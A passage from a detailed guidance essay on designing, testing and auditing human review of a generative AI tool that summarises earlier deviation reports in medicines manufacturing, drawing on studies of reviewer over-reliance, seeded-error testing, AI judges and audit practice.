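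An AI model is a cheaper second reviewer, but AI models' misses are correlated too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, so the panel was worth about two independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so using more accurate judges may make the panel less diverse.

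Pooling can nevertheless find errors that a single system misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The experiment did not count false alarms, so it can't show how much work the pooled list would give a human reviewer. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting information.

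### Errors that no single output reveals

A single detection rate does not distinguish errors a reviewer can see from those they cannot. A reviewer who reads only the summary and its cited sources will almost never detect an omitted report, however careful they are. The detection rate is also close to zero for Bhandari's misclassified deviations, because each looked reasonable on its own.

Suppose a quarter of the tool's errors are of this kind, so 2% of all summaries contain an error the reviewer can't see and 6% contain one they can. If the reviewer finds 60% of the visible errors, the remaining error rate is 5.5%, not 4.4%. Even a reviewer who noticed every visible error would leave 3.2%, which is worse than the 3% for work by hand. The firm would have to add a separate search or have the process owner compare many summaries, because more training or time per summary would not solve this.

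*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) builds the same distinction into a simulation of SNAP, the US food benefit programme. In the simulation, an AI system reads each application and flags possible mistakes, and an experienced official checks the flags before the state pays. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the system flags 80% of the errors that leave some trace in the file and that the official corrects 80% of those, which removes 64% of the traceable errors. The system flags none of the errors that leave no trace, such as missing income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

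In the simulation, officials check the AI's flags first, then use a statistical risk score to choose unflagged cases for ordinary review. A medicines firm could similarly require a full manual search whenever equipment has a history of recurring faults, even if the summary looks complete. Under Chohlas-Wood's main assumptions, using risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. But nobody has yet shown that an AI system can find SNAP errors as well as the simulation assumes, so the comparison is a reason to run a trial, not evidence that the method works.

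Automated monitoring, which ISPE preferred to checking every output, can miss the same omissions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unreviewed outputs as *e*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*), where *e* is the error rate among all outputs, *b* is the share of all outputs sent for review, and *s* is the share of wrong outputs sent for review. For example, if 8% of summaries are wrong and a monitor sends an investigator 20% of all summaries, including half of the wrong ones, 5% of the unreviewed summaries are wrong.

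### The time test

The tool is worth using only if generating, checking and repairing its output takes less time than doing the work by hand. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made this calculation in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The calculation assumes that experts use the attempt if it is better than their own work and otherwise do the whole task by hand. On that assumption, experts would work at 1.12 times their normal speed with GPT-5 and 0.87 times with the older GPT-4o.

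Those models are now old, and with a better one, fewer experts would have to start again. But they would still need time to review its work. Lijo calculates that even if every GPT-5 attempt had been perfect, reviewing them all would have limited the gain to about 3.6 times.

For the deviation tool, suppose a search by hand takes 60 minutes. Generating a summary takes 3 minutes, checking it takes 25, and repairing it if needed takes 20. The reviewer changes about 6% of summaries, so repairs add only about a minute on average. The total is about 29 minutes, a saving of about 31.

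This passes the time test, but the detection rate was only 60%. If the reviewer has to repeat the whole search to reach 78%, checking alone takes 60 minutes and the tool saves no time. The tool passes both tests only if checking a summary well is much quicker than producing one. Linking each statement to its exact source passage may therefore help more than making the model slightly more accurate.

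The firm should measure time and error detection together, since reviewers can save time by checking less. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospitals, describes a tool that cut the median time for a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. Researchers checked 11 of the summaries for safety and found that nine contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify.

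Reviewers may also check less because they trust the tool too much. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When told the true rate, it let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained an error after its review. This experiment did not involve people, but it suggests that a firm should be careful about telling reviewers that a tool is reliable.

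Lijo also suggests weighing time against errors by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. In the deviation example, the firm saves 31 minutes per summary and adds about 1.4 errors per hundred summaries, so the tool saves time overall only if an extra error takes less than about 38 hours to put right. An ordinary business might accept that exchange, but a medicines firm that follows the "no decrease" clause could not, because the clause rules out exchanging accuracy for time.

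### Measuring the human baseline

The 3% figure for work by hand has been an assumption so far, and in practice this number is often missing. AI research has the same gap. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests of AI models that interpret images and found that 52 gave no human result for comparison. Only one stated how much time the people had.

There seems to be no published figure for how often investigators miss earlier deviations. The closest comparison is with clinical trials, where staff copy facts from medical records into a database. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008, and found error rates of 6.57% for facts taken from records and 0.29% for facts typed from a form. Searching for deviations is more like taking facts from records, because it requires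 judgement about what a record means.

Federal law requires a measured baseline for SNAP. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported that overpayments and underpayments amounted to 10.62% of benefits in the 2025 fiscal year. States with an error rate of 6% or more may have to pay part of the cost of the benefits.

| Work done by people | Error rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking facts from medical records (Garza and colleagues) | 6.57% | Data fields |
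| Typing data once (Garza and colleagues) | 0.29% | Data fields |
| Typing data twice and comparing (Garza and colleagues) | 0.14% | Data fields |
| Deciding SNAP benefits (USDA) | 10.62% | Dollars |

A firm should not use any of these rates as its own baseline. In the studies of medical records alone, rates ranged from 0.7% to nearly 28%, and Garza and colleagues note that different ways of counting can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The unit used to calculate the rate matters even more. At one site in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, staff initially entered 1.54% of the data fields wrongly, but those errors affected 44% of the people in the study. A deviation summary with 20 statements could likewise have a low error rate per statement and a high one per summary.

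The SNAP method is a better model. As Chohlas-Wood describes it, each state draws a random sample of cases every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information to work out what the state should have paid, rather than just asking whether the original decision looks reasonable.

A medicines firm can do the same with deviations that investigators closed before the tool arrived, even if it now uses the tool every day. Two experts thoroughly search the archive for each sampled deviation, without seeing what the original investigator found, and settle any disagreements. This would fit the draft annex, in which PIC/S suggests having several experts independently verify the answers in a test set. The same experts then check a sample of searches made with the tool, preferably without knowing which searches used it. CIOMS also recommends considering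 whether people and AI together perform better than a fully manual process, but says that drug safety has little experience of such studies.

The experts will make mistakes too, and false alarms matter most when real errors are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for this in an AI judge that recognised 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches. If an auditor were equally accurate at recognising wrong and right searches, a true error rate of 3% would appear to be about 5.7%. A firm that used the uncorrected figure as its baseline would conclude that a reviewed process with 4.4% errors was an improvement. The correction, known as Rogan–Gladen, is:

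true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong searches that the auditor recognises as wrong, and specificity is the share of right searches that the auditor recognises as right. The firm can estimate both by giving the auditor some searches that it already knows to be right or wrong.

The baseline also needs an interval. If the experts find 9 errors in 300 old searches, the rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. That includes 4.4%, so the firm can't say whether the reviewed process is worse. Much of the sample provides little information about missed reports, because an investigator cannot miss an earlier report that doesn't exist. If 15% of deviations have a precedent and investigators miss a fifth of those, 3% of all searches are wrong, but a sample of 300 contains only about 45 searches with a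 precedent to miss. A sample of 300 deviations with known precedents would measure how often investigators miss one much more precisely. The firm would still need an ordinary random sample to learn how often precedents exist and how often investigators report one that isn't relevant.

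## Setting up the review and testing the reviewers

Once a firm knows the detection rate it needs, it can design a review that could reach that rate. In the deviation example, reviewers had to notice about 78% of wrong summaries to match investigators who search by hand. Telling reviewers to read carefully will probably not be enough. The firm has to decide what they check, what they see first and how long they have, and then test whether they reach the required rate.

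### Every output or a sample

If a reviewer checks one summary in ten, about nine-tenths of the errors stay in the files, however good the reviewer is. Checking a random sample can measure the tool's performance but corrects few of its errors. Someone should therefore check every output while a tool is largely untested.

Checking every output is tiring. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline marks or answers where the AI was likely to be weak. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many errors participants caught, and almost any check would be unpleasant at 15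 seconds per answer. Even so, a firm that wants every output checked has to limit how many each reviewer gets.

A firm can also vary the depth of the check. An investigator might compare every summary with its sources and repeat the whole archive search for a random one in ten. The repeated searches show how often the tool misses a report.

### Searching before reading the summary

An investigator who looks for similar reports before reading the summary can compare it with what they found. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI code auditors that also reviews research on people, reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

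Reviewers have to think seriously about their first answer, though. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 35.9% when they had the most. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment. Still, the result suggests that a hasty guess does little to keep a reviewer from deferring to the AI.

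*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases, found that whether the AI gave its opinion first or second made no significant difference. The clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with their usual resources. The order may have mattered so little because, in both versions, the clinicians made their own assessment and the AI then compared that assessment with its own. The AI alone scored 90%, so the trial mostly shows what happens when the advice is good.

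For the deviation tool, investigators could run a ten-minute keyword search and note the closest reports before they open the summary. In the earlier example, 2% of summaries contained an error that nobody could detect by reading the summary. If the search reveals half of those errors, the error rate falls from 5.5% to about 4.5%, while the time saved per summary falls from 31 minutes to 21. That seems worthwhile, although 4.5% is still worse than the 3% for work done by hand.

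Asking reviewers how confident they feel is easier but seems to achieve less. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), having people rate their own confidence did not substantially improve their ability to tell when to follow the AI. Showing them the AI's confidence helped, but a language model has no reliable confidence score to show.

### Linking statements to their sources

Links to source passages save the reviewer from searching a 30-page report for one drying time. But as *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out, a reader who follows a citation must still decide whether the passage supports the statement.

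*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious design. The software split an AI's answers and the underlying scientific papers into separate claims, then showed which of the answer's claims had no support and which of the papers' claims it had left out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this software and with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI significantly less when they used the new software, but did not edit its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of extra editing to the cluttered screen and the lack of time.

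The result is discouraging, but the experiment measured how much text people changed, not whether they corrected the errors. A reviewer who changes "45 minutes" to "54 minutes" fixes a serious mistake by editing only two characters. A firm that tries such software should count the errors left in the final text.

The passages also have to be the right length. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people tested a tool that finds the text behind an AI's answer. They judged the amount of information right 82% of the time, but found long passages hard to use and wanted the relevant sentences highlighted.

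Generated explanations are a poor substitute for sources. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), AI-written analysis of each case did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance. A plausible reason for such results, given in *Trusting the Tool*, is that explanations help when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. A link to a sentence in an old report does this, but a paragraph of fluent reasons usually gives the reviewer more to check.

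### A checklist of known failures

A checklist should name errors that the tool is known to make, because "check for accuracy" gives the reviewer nothing specific to look for. Drapeau suggests several errors that a firm can test for, including invented references, altered facts and unsupported claims about causes. Kayla Britt, in Med Device Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Classify*, adds the example of a draft deviation summary that cites a superseded version of a procedure.

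| Failure | What the reviewer does | A seeded error to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented report | Opens every cited report | A plausible number with no report behind it |
| Altered fact | Compares names, dates and figures with the source | A drying time of 54 minutes instead of 45 |
| Outdated source | Checks which version was in force | A limit from a withdrawn procedure |
| Unsupported cause | Finds the report that established the cause | "Caused by" where the report has "possibly related to" |
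| Task exceeded | Looks for advice that the tool should not give | A proposed risk class at the end |
| Missed report | Runs a separate search | A summary without the closest precedent |

Reviewers can tick boxes without doing the checks, so the form should require an entry they can get only by doing them, such as the number of the closest report their own search found. Nobody seems to have tested a checklist like this on reviewers of deviation summaries. The firm can find out whether it helps by testing some reviewers with it and some without.

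Britt recommends recording where an error began as well as what type it is. The withdrawn procedure may have reached the summary because someone left it in the archive, or because the model ignored the version number. The reviewer sees the same mistake either way, but each cause needs a different fix.

### Second readers, time and the power to stop

Two people who read the same fluent summary tend to miss some of the same errors. A second reader is probably more useful doing a different job. For example, the first reader could compare the summary with its sources while the second searches the archive without seeing the summary. This uses up the time the tool saves, so the firm might use a second reader only for equipment with a history of recurring faults.

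The firm should use its own tests to set the time for each review. If reviewers reached the required detection rate when they spent 25 minutes on each summary, an investigator with two hours can review four. If the department assigns eight, the investigator has only 15 minutes for each, and the tests don't show that reviewers can reach the required rate in that time.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (for example, they must not be exhausted), and the motivation to do the job properly.

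A firm can easily undermine the last condition by accident. An investigator who rejects a summary may have to search by hand for an hour, whereas approving it finishes the task. If the firm doesn't allow time for this search, it penalises investigators for finding errors. They should be able to reject a summary without a manager's permission and without missing a target.

Stopping the tool altogether is a bigger decision because it affects every site. A workable rule is that any reviewer can suspend the tool for their own cases, and the process owner must decide within a day whether to suspend it for everyone. The firm should also agree in advance on events that trigger a suspension, such as two missed precedents in a month, so the process owner doesn't have to argue for one while everyone is busy.

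### Choosing reviewers

A reviewer should be able to do the task without the tool. In *AI Knows Best?*, workers recruited online accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than tutors did. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, wrong AI estimates misled senior residents much less than junior ones (odds ratio 0.09). At that ratio, if junior residents had answered wrongly half the time, senior residents would have done so about 8% of the time. With so few residents, the true effect could be considerably smaller.

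A few years of experience may not be enough for reviewers to catch an AI tool's errors. In the mammography study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was wrong. Their result was much closer to that of inexperienced radiologists than to that of very experienced ones.

The firm can test candidates' search skills directly by giving them deviations with known precedents and asking them to find those precedents by hand. It should repeat the test regularly, because people who always use the tool may lose the skill. If investigators do one search in ten without the tool, they stay in practice and the firm gets new data for its human baseline.

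A reviewer should also be independent of whoever produced the output. This is difficult for the deviation tool because the investigator who requests the summary knows the equipment best but also wants to close the case. A reasonable compromise is for the investigator to review each summary and for someone outside the department to recheck a random sample. Whoever bought or configured the tool should not judge how well it works.

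### Test vials and test images

Medicines factories already test people whose job is to find rare defects. Inspectors examine vials of injectable medicine by eye for particles, cracks and bad seals. The European Commission's guideline on sterile medicines requires inspectors to requalify at least once a year, using samples from the factory's library of defects. The test must reflect worst-case conditions, including fatigue and the time available. The United States Pharmacopeia recommends that new inspectors pass the test three times and that the firm limit how many good vials they reject.

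It is hard to decide which defects an inspector should find, because some particles are barely visible. Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published a solution in 1980. Experienced inspectors examine the same vials many times, and the firm records how often they reject each one. Vials that they reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone". A new inspection method must reject the vials in this zone at least as reliably as the experienced inspectors did.

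A firm can grade seeded errors in the same way. If nine out of ten experts notice an altered drying time, the problem is with a reviewer who misses it. If only two in ten notice a missing precedent, the problem is probably with the review method, and the firm should change it before blaming anyone. People remember text much better than vials, though, so the firm needs many experts to read each summary once, rather than a few to read it repeatedly.

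Airports test their security screeners during ordinary work. Software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether they found the threat. EU rules let screeners do their regular training this way only if the software's library has at least 6,000 images, so that screeners can't memorize them.

Both models are useful because a realistic formal test takes too long. To include 20 errors at a rate of one in ten, the firm needs 200 summaries, which take 83 hours to review at 25 minutes each. If half the summaries are wrong, 40 are enough and the test takes about 17 hours, but reviewers will be unusually alert. The firm can use the shorter test to qualify people, then seed errors into their daily work to see whether they still perform as well.

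Suppose one summary in 20 contains a seeded error, and each investigator reads five summaries a week. Each investigator then sees about 13 seeded errors a year. That is too few to judge one person reliably, but ten investigators together provide about 130. Seeding should also keep investigators more alert, because they see errors more often. If 2% of the tool's own summaries are wrong, each investigator will see an error about every three weeks with seeding, instead of every ten weeks without it.

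The software must reveal each seeded error as soon as the reviewer has decided, and replace the summary with the correct one. Otherwise the firm's own test could put a false statement into a GMP record. Reviewers should know that the firm seeds errors, but not which summaries contain them.

Seeded errors test only the step where someone looks at the output. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered scanners and physical searches as well as image reading. A firm can similarly follow a few deviations with known precedents from the first report to the finished investigation and check whether the precedent appears in the conclusion.

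### Pass marks, retakes and agreement

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Agreement with an accurate tool does not demonstrate this ability, because a person who accepts everything also agrees with it. The scoring scheme in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) avoids this problem by separating four outcomes. The table applies the scheme to three invented reviewers who each read 20 wrong summaries and 20 right ones.

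| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a wrong summary | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Accepts a wrong summary | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Accepts a right summary | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| Rejects a right summary | 8 | 1 | 0 |

C approves every summary. In daily work, where 8% of summaries are wrong, C would make the right decision 92% of the time, about as often as B (93%) and far more often than A (62%). The firm therefore has to score detection separately from false alarms. A catches the most errors, but out of every thousand summaries A would send about 370 correct ones back for an hour's search, which would cancel most of the time saved.

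The firm also needs a pass mark for each type of failure. If a fifth of the seeded errors are missed reports, a reviewer who catches none of those but all the others still scores 80%, above the 78% the process needs.

Retakes make a test easier to pass by luck. Suppose a reviewer must find at least 18 of 20 seeded errors to pass. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 78% has about a 15% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A reviewer who fails should get training on the errors they missed and then take a test with new errors, and the firm should keep every result.

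When two reviewers judge the same summaries, frequent disagreement usually means that the instructions are unclear. But the raw rate of agreement can mislead when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each reject 10% of summaries at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 91% of summaries, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even a kappa of 1 does not show that they are right, since both may have missed the same report.

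### Qualified for one system, version and use

Drapeau argues that a person should be qualified for a specific use of a specific version of a system, against criteria the firm set beforehand, and not as "AI qualified" in general. If any of these changes, the firm has to reassess the qualification. For example, an investigator qualified to check summaries would need a separate test before checking proposed root causes.

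This is a proposal in a trade journal, not a rule. It fits the evidence well, because reviewers learn to look for the errors they have seen, and a new version of the tool may make different ones. Visual inspectors may similarly need a new test when the factory introduces an unusual container.

Suppose 12 investigators each read five summaries a week, and the vendor releases three versions a year. Applied strictly, the retesting requirement would mean a 17-hour test for everyone after each release. That would take about 600 hours a year, more than a third of the 1,600 hours the tool saves. Drapeau limits the requirement to a "material update", so somebody has to decide which updates are material. The process owner could run the new version on a stored set of past requests and compare its errors with the old version's. If the error rate and the kinds of error look the same, a few seeded errors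 in daily work should be enough to test the reviewers. If the tool has stopped inventing report numbers and started omitting reports, everyone needs a new test.

Some other events should also trigger a new test:

- The firm adds a site, a language or a new type of record to the archive.
- The reviewer moves to a different role or returns from a long absence.
- The reviewer misses too many seeded errors, or an audit finds a serious error they approved.
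- The firm shortens the time for each review or changes what the reviewer sees on the screen.

An annual test would catch slower changes, such as a gradual loss of skill.

### The packaging site

Even well-qualified reviewers can miss a fault that affects a whole group of outputs. This happened at Bhandari's client, where a classifier trained at a sterile site never rated a packaging site's deviations "high". According to Bhandari's account in Pharmaceutical Online, the tool also prompted the person who reported each deviation with a few questions, and drafted the corrective and preventive action along with the risk class. The drafted action presumably made the wrong ratings more convincing, since a modest action seems sensible beside a "low" rating.

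A reviewer could not have recognised the fault from one case, because most deviations deserve a medium or low rating. If 15% of a site's deviations deserve a high rating, the chance of seeing no high ratings among ten deviations is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, which is not grounds for suspicion. Among 40 deviations the chance is about 0.15%, so the absence of high ratings is almost certainly not luck.

The firm could also have found the fault before the site began to use the tool. PIC/S gives geographical site as an example of a subgroup that a firm should test separately, and testing the tool on a few dozen old packaging deviations would probably have revealed the fault. PIC/S would also have firms check regularly whether a model's inputs still resemble the data it was built for. That check would have shown a mismatch from the first day, because the model was built for a sterile site and the new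 reports never mention sterility.

### Checks across many outputs

A process owner has to compare outputs by site, product, equipment and model version. For a classifier, the obvious figure to compare is the share of cases in each risk class. For the deviation tool, the owner can compare how often summaries report no precedent and which parts of the archive they cite. If the packaging site wrote 20% of the archived reports but those reports receive only 2% of the citations, the search may be missing them because of how the site describes faults.

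A difference between sites justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a fault, because packaging may have fewer serious deviations than sterile filling. The same site's record from before the tool was introduced is a better comparison. The process owner can also have an expert re-rate 30 of the site's deviations without seeing the earlier ratings.

Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms. If the process owner makes 30 comparisons each quarter and investigates any result that would occur by chance one time in 20, there is about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in any given quarter. Choosing a few important comparisons in advance helps, as does checking whether an odd result continues into the next quarter.

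### Flagging suspicious outputs

ISPE preferred to have automated monitoring flag unusual outputs for experts, instead of having people check everything.

Having an expert review only the summaries that a monitor flags can find more errors in less time than checking every summary. Suppose 80 of 1,000 summaries are wrong. Checking all 1,000 for 25 minutes each takes about 417 hours and, at a 60% detection rate, finds 48 errors. If a monitor flags 200 summaries and an expert spends an hour on each, the review takes 200 hours. Suppose the expert notices 85% of the errors in those summaries. If the monitor flags 64 of the 80 wrong summaries, the expert finds about 54 errors. If it flags only 40 of them, the expert finds 34. The expert finds more errors than the full check if the monitor flags more than about 71% of the wrong summaries.

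A firm with a new tool doesn't know that share and has to estimate it by checking a random sample of the unflagged summaries, where errors are rarer and harder to find. The monitor may also share the tool's blind spots. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* recommends AI judges for screening cases for human review, but warns of correlated errors when one AI system evaluates another. A monitor trained on the same sterile-site data would not have flagged anything unusual about the packaging site.

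A firm can also use flags to guide a check of every output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested something close to this with 72 doctors, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in the model's advice. Some doctors also saw a general reminder of the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three AI models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone, though the 95% interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the two additions helped, or whether people would start to ignore cases with a green light after several months.

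It is sensible to start by checking everything, using the flags as a guide, and recording which errors the flags miss. Reviewers can then move to ISPE's method if the record supports it, except for decisions about people in which the law requires meaningful human involvement every time.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent might search the archive, open a batch record, draft the summary, enter it in the deviation file and notify the production manager. Drapeau notes that the word "agent" does not appear in draft Annex 22. An agent built on a language model is still generative AI, so the draft's limits on critical uses apply to it.

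Steps that only read information rarely need approval if the software logs them. A person should approve a step before it changes a GMP record, sends something outside the department, or does anything else that is hard to undo. Approval is also worthwhile when many later steps depend on one choice, such as which equipment the agent treats as similar.

Some systems show a plan for approval before they start. People can approve a plan as uncritically as a finished text, so *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that make people think about the plan first. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions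 reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort, and asking both questions did not improve on it. Participants found the question about changed steps more helpful, so a firm should not choose between such measures by asking staff which they like.

A reviewer might notice that the deviation agent's plan assumes all sites use the same name for a machine. But a reviewer cannot catch a later failure by approving a plan, such as a search that returns nothing because of a typing error.

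Approving each step soon becomes impractical. If each approval takes 30 seconds and the final summary still needs a 25-minute check, reviewing an agent's 70-step search takes an hour, as long as doing the search by hand. Rushed approvals can miss errors. If each of 40 steps independently has a 1% chance of error and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong steps, about 15% of cases will still contain an uncorrected error. The reviewer may also be unable to judge step 30 without remembering what happened in step 12.

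At that point the firm should limit what the agent can do. It can give the agent read-only access to the archive and have it place every proposed change in a holding area, where a person compares the complete set with the sources before anything takes effect. It can also have the agent stop under fixed conditions, such as an empty search result or a record from an unfamiliar site. If the work needs dozens of irreversible actions that nobody has time to examine, human review cannot make up for the missing validation, and the firm should keep the agent off that task.

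## Keeping records and auditing the review

An auditor or inspector will want evidence that the review works in practice. Auditors separately assess whether the review could find the errors that matter if people followed the procedure (its design) and whether people did follow it throughout the audit period (its operation). The design is poor if the procedure for the deviation tool does not include a separate search of the archive, because even a perfect reader will not notice a missing report. If the procedure includes the search but investigators skip it every December, the operation is poor.

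Financial auditors have long had to judge from records whether somebody else read a document properly. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the managers of US public companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and outside auditors must give their own opinion on those controls at larger companies. Many of the controls are management reviews, in which someone reads a report and investigates anything that looks wrong. Medicines inspectors have to make the same kind of judgment, although the auditing standards do not bind them.

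### Why a signature is not enough

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its inspectors examined 309 audits at eight firms in 2010 and found that in 46 (15%), the auditor lacked enough evidence for an opinion on the company's controls. Poor testing of management reviews was a common fault. In response, the board's staff issued an alert. *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013) warns that checking for a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective.

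A signature shows that someone accepted responsibility, but it looks the same whether they spent five seconds or 25 minutes on the summary. The PCAOB staff want auditors to select some reviews and find out what steps the reviewer took, what they concluded, and whether anyone corrected the errors they found.

Correct results are not enough to show that the review works either. The PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. If the deviation tool gets 2% of summaries wrong, a sample of 30 will contain no errors about 55% of the time, even if nobody has reviewed any of them.

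### How precise the review has to be

Auditors call a review precise if it would detect an error large enough to matter. In the PCAOB staff's example, a company has four branches. Each month, the financial controller at each branch compares its expenses with the forecast and the previous year, and investigates any difference above a threshold set by the chief financial officer.

Suppose the threshold is $50,000, and one branch overstates its expenses by $40,000 every month. The controller never investigates, and the error reaches $480,000 by the end of the year. If an error of $400,000 would mislead investors, the review is too coarse, even if every controller follows it perfectly. Comparing only the company's total expenses would be even coarser, because an overstatement at one branch could cancel an understatement at another.

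Precision also depends on how well the reviewer can predict the right answer. A branch controller knows roughly what the rent should be, but an investigator doesn't know which earlier reports a summary should cite unless they have already searched the archive. Having investigators search first also helps the auditor, who can compare the list of reports they found with the summary.

An auditor can test whether an investigator compared each statement in the summary with its source and ran a separate search, but not whether the investigator "checked that the summary is reasonable". The auditor would also ask whether the investigator is competent to do the review, has the authority to reject the summary, and finishes the review before anyone uses the summary.

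### Asking, watching, inspecting and repeating

Auditors have four usual ways to test a control. They generally regard asking as the weakest and reperformance as the strongest.

| Test | What the auditor does | If the AI step cannot be rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Has the investigator explain how they review a summary | Still possible, but people may describe the procedure instead of what they do |
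| Watching | Sits beside the investigator during a review | Still possible, but people take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspecting records | Reads the drafts, edits, notes and access logs | Still possible if the firm saved them |
| Reperformance | Repeats the review and compares the findings | Possible for the human review, but not for the tool's output |

The auditor can still use reperformance, because repeating the review doesn't require running the tool. Running the tool again would prove little, since the same request can produce different text. The auditor instead takes the original draft and the reports it drew on, follows the investigator's procedure, and compares the results with the investigator's findings. The auditor in the PCAOB staff's example does much the same with the branch controllers' figures.

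The auditor needs the tool's draft as it stood before anyone edited it. The approved text alone lets the auditor find errors that the investigator missed, but not those that the investigator corrected. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether a text has few errors because the tool made few or because the investigator corrected them.

Reperformance is better at exposing a review that isn't happening than at measuring how well a review works. Suppose the auditor repeats the review for 60 drafts and finds five errors, four of which the investigator had corrected. The detection rate is 80%, but with only five errors the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 96%. The firm's own seeded-error tests provide better figures, but the auditor should repeat some of the scoring, especially if the people who ran the tests report to the manager responsible for the review.

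Auditors often test a control in the middle of the year and then look for evidence that it kept working until the end. The PCAOB staff accept inquiry alone as that evidence only when the risk is low, for example because little time has passed and nothing significant has changed. If the auditor tested the review in June and the vendor replaced the model in September, the auditor should test the review again.

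The inspectors also criticised auditors who tested a few of a company's locations and assumed that the others worked the same way. Bhandari's client made a similar assumption about its packaging site.

### The information the reviewer relies on

Even a careful reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion from an incomplete or inaccurate report. Suppose a finance manager reads a list of overdue invoices every month to estimate how much customers will fail to pay. If the software's query leaves out a subsidiary, the manager can examine every line and still miss that subsidiary's bad debts. An auditor who tests this review must also test the controls that keep the list complete and accurate. PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors had not examined the query that selected the data, or had relied on tests of general computer controls that did not cover a customised query.

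An investigator who reads only the deviation tool's summary is in the same position as this manager. The summary is a system-generated report, so approving it means little without separate evidence that it is complete and accurate. But the firm introduced the review because it lacked that evidence for the tool. The argument is therefore circular, because the firm uses the review to justify trusting the tool when the review is reliable only if the tool's summary is.

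For an ordinary query, an auditor can read the selection rule and check that nobody has changed it. A language model has no readable rule for what it leaves out of a summary, so the auditor has to look for gaps at each stage:

- **The archive.** If the firm has 12,400 closed reports but the tool's search index contains only 11,900, the other 500 cannot appear in any summary.
- **The search.** The auditor can take deviations with known precedents and see whether the tool retrieves them.
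- **The summary.** The auditor can compare the text with the retrieved passages to see what the model changed or left out.

The investigator can break the circle by using evidence from outside the summary, which means opening the cited reports and running a separate search.

### What COSO says about human review

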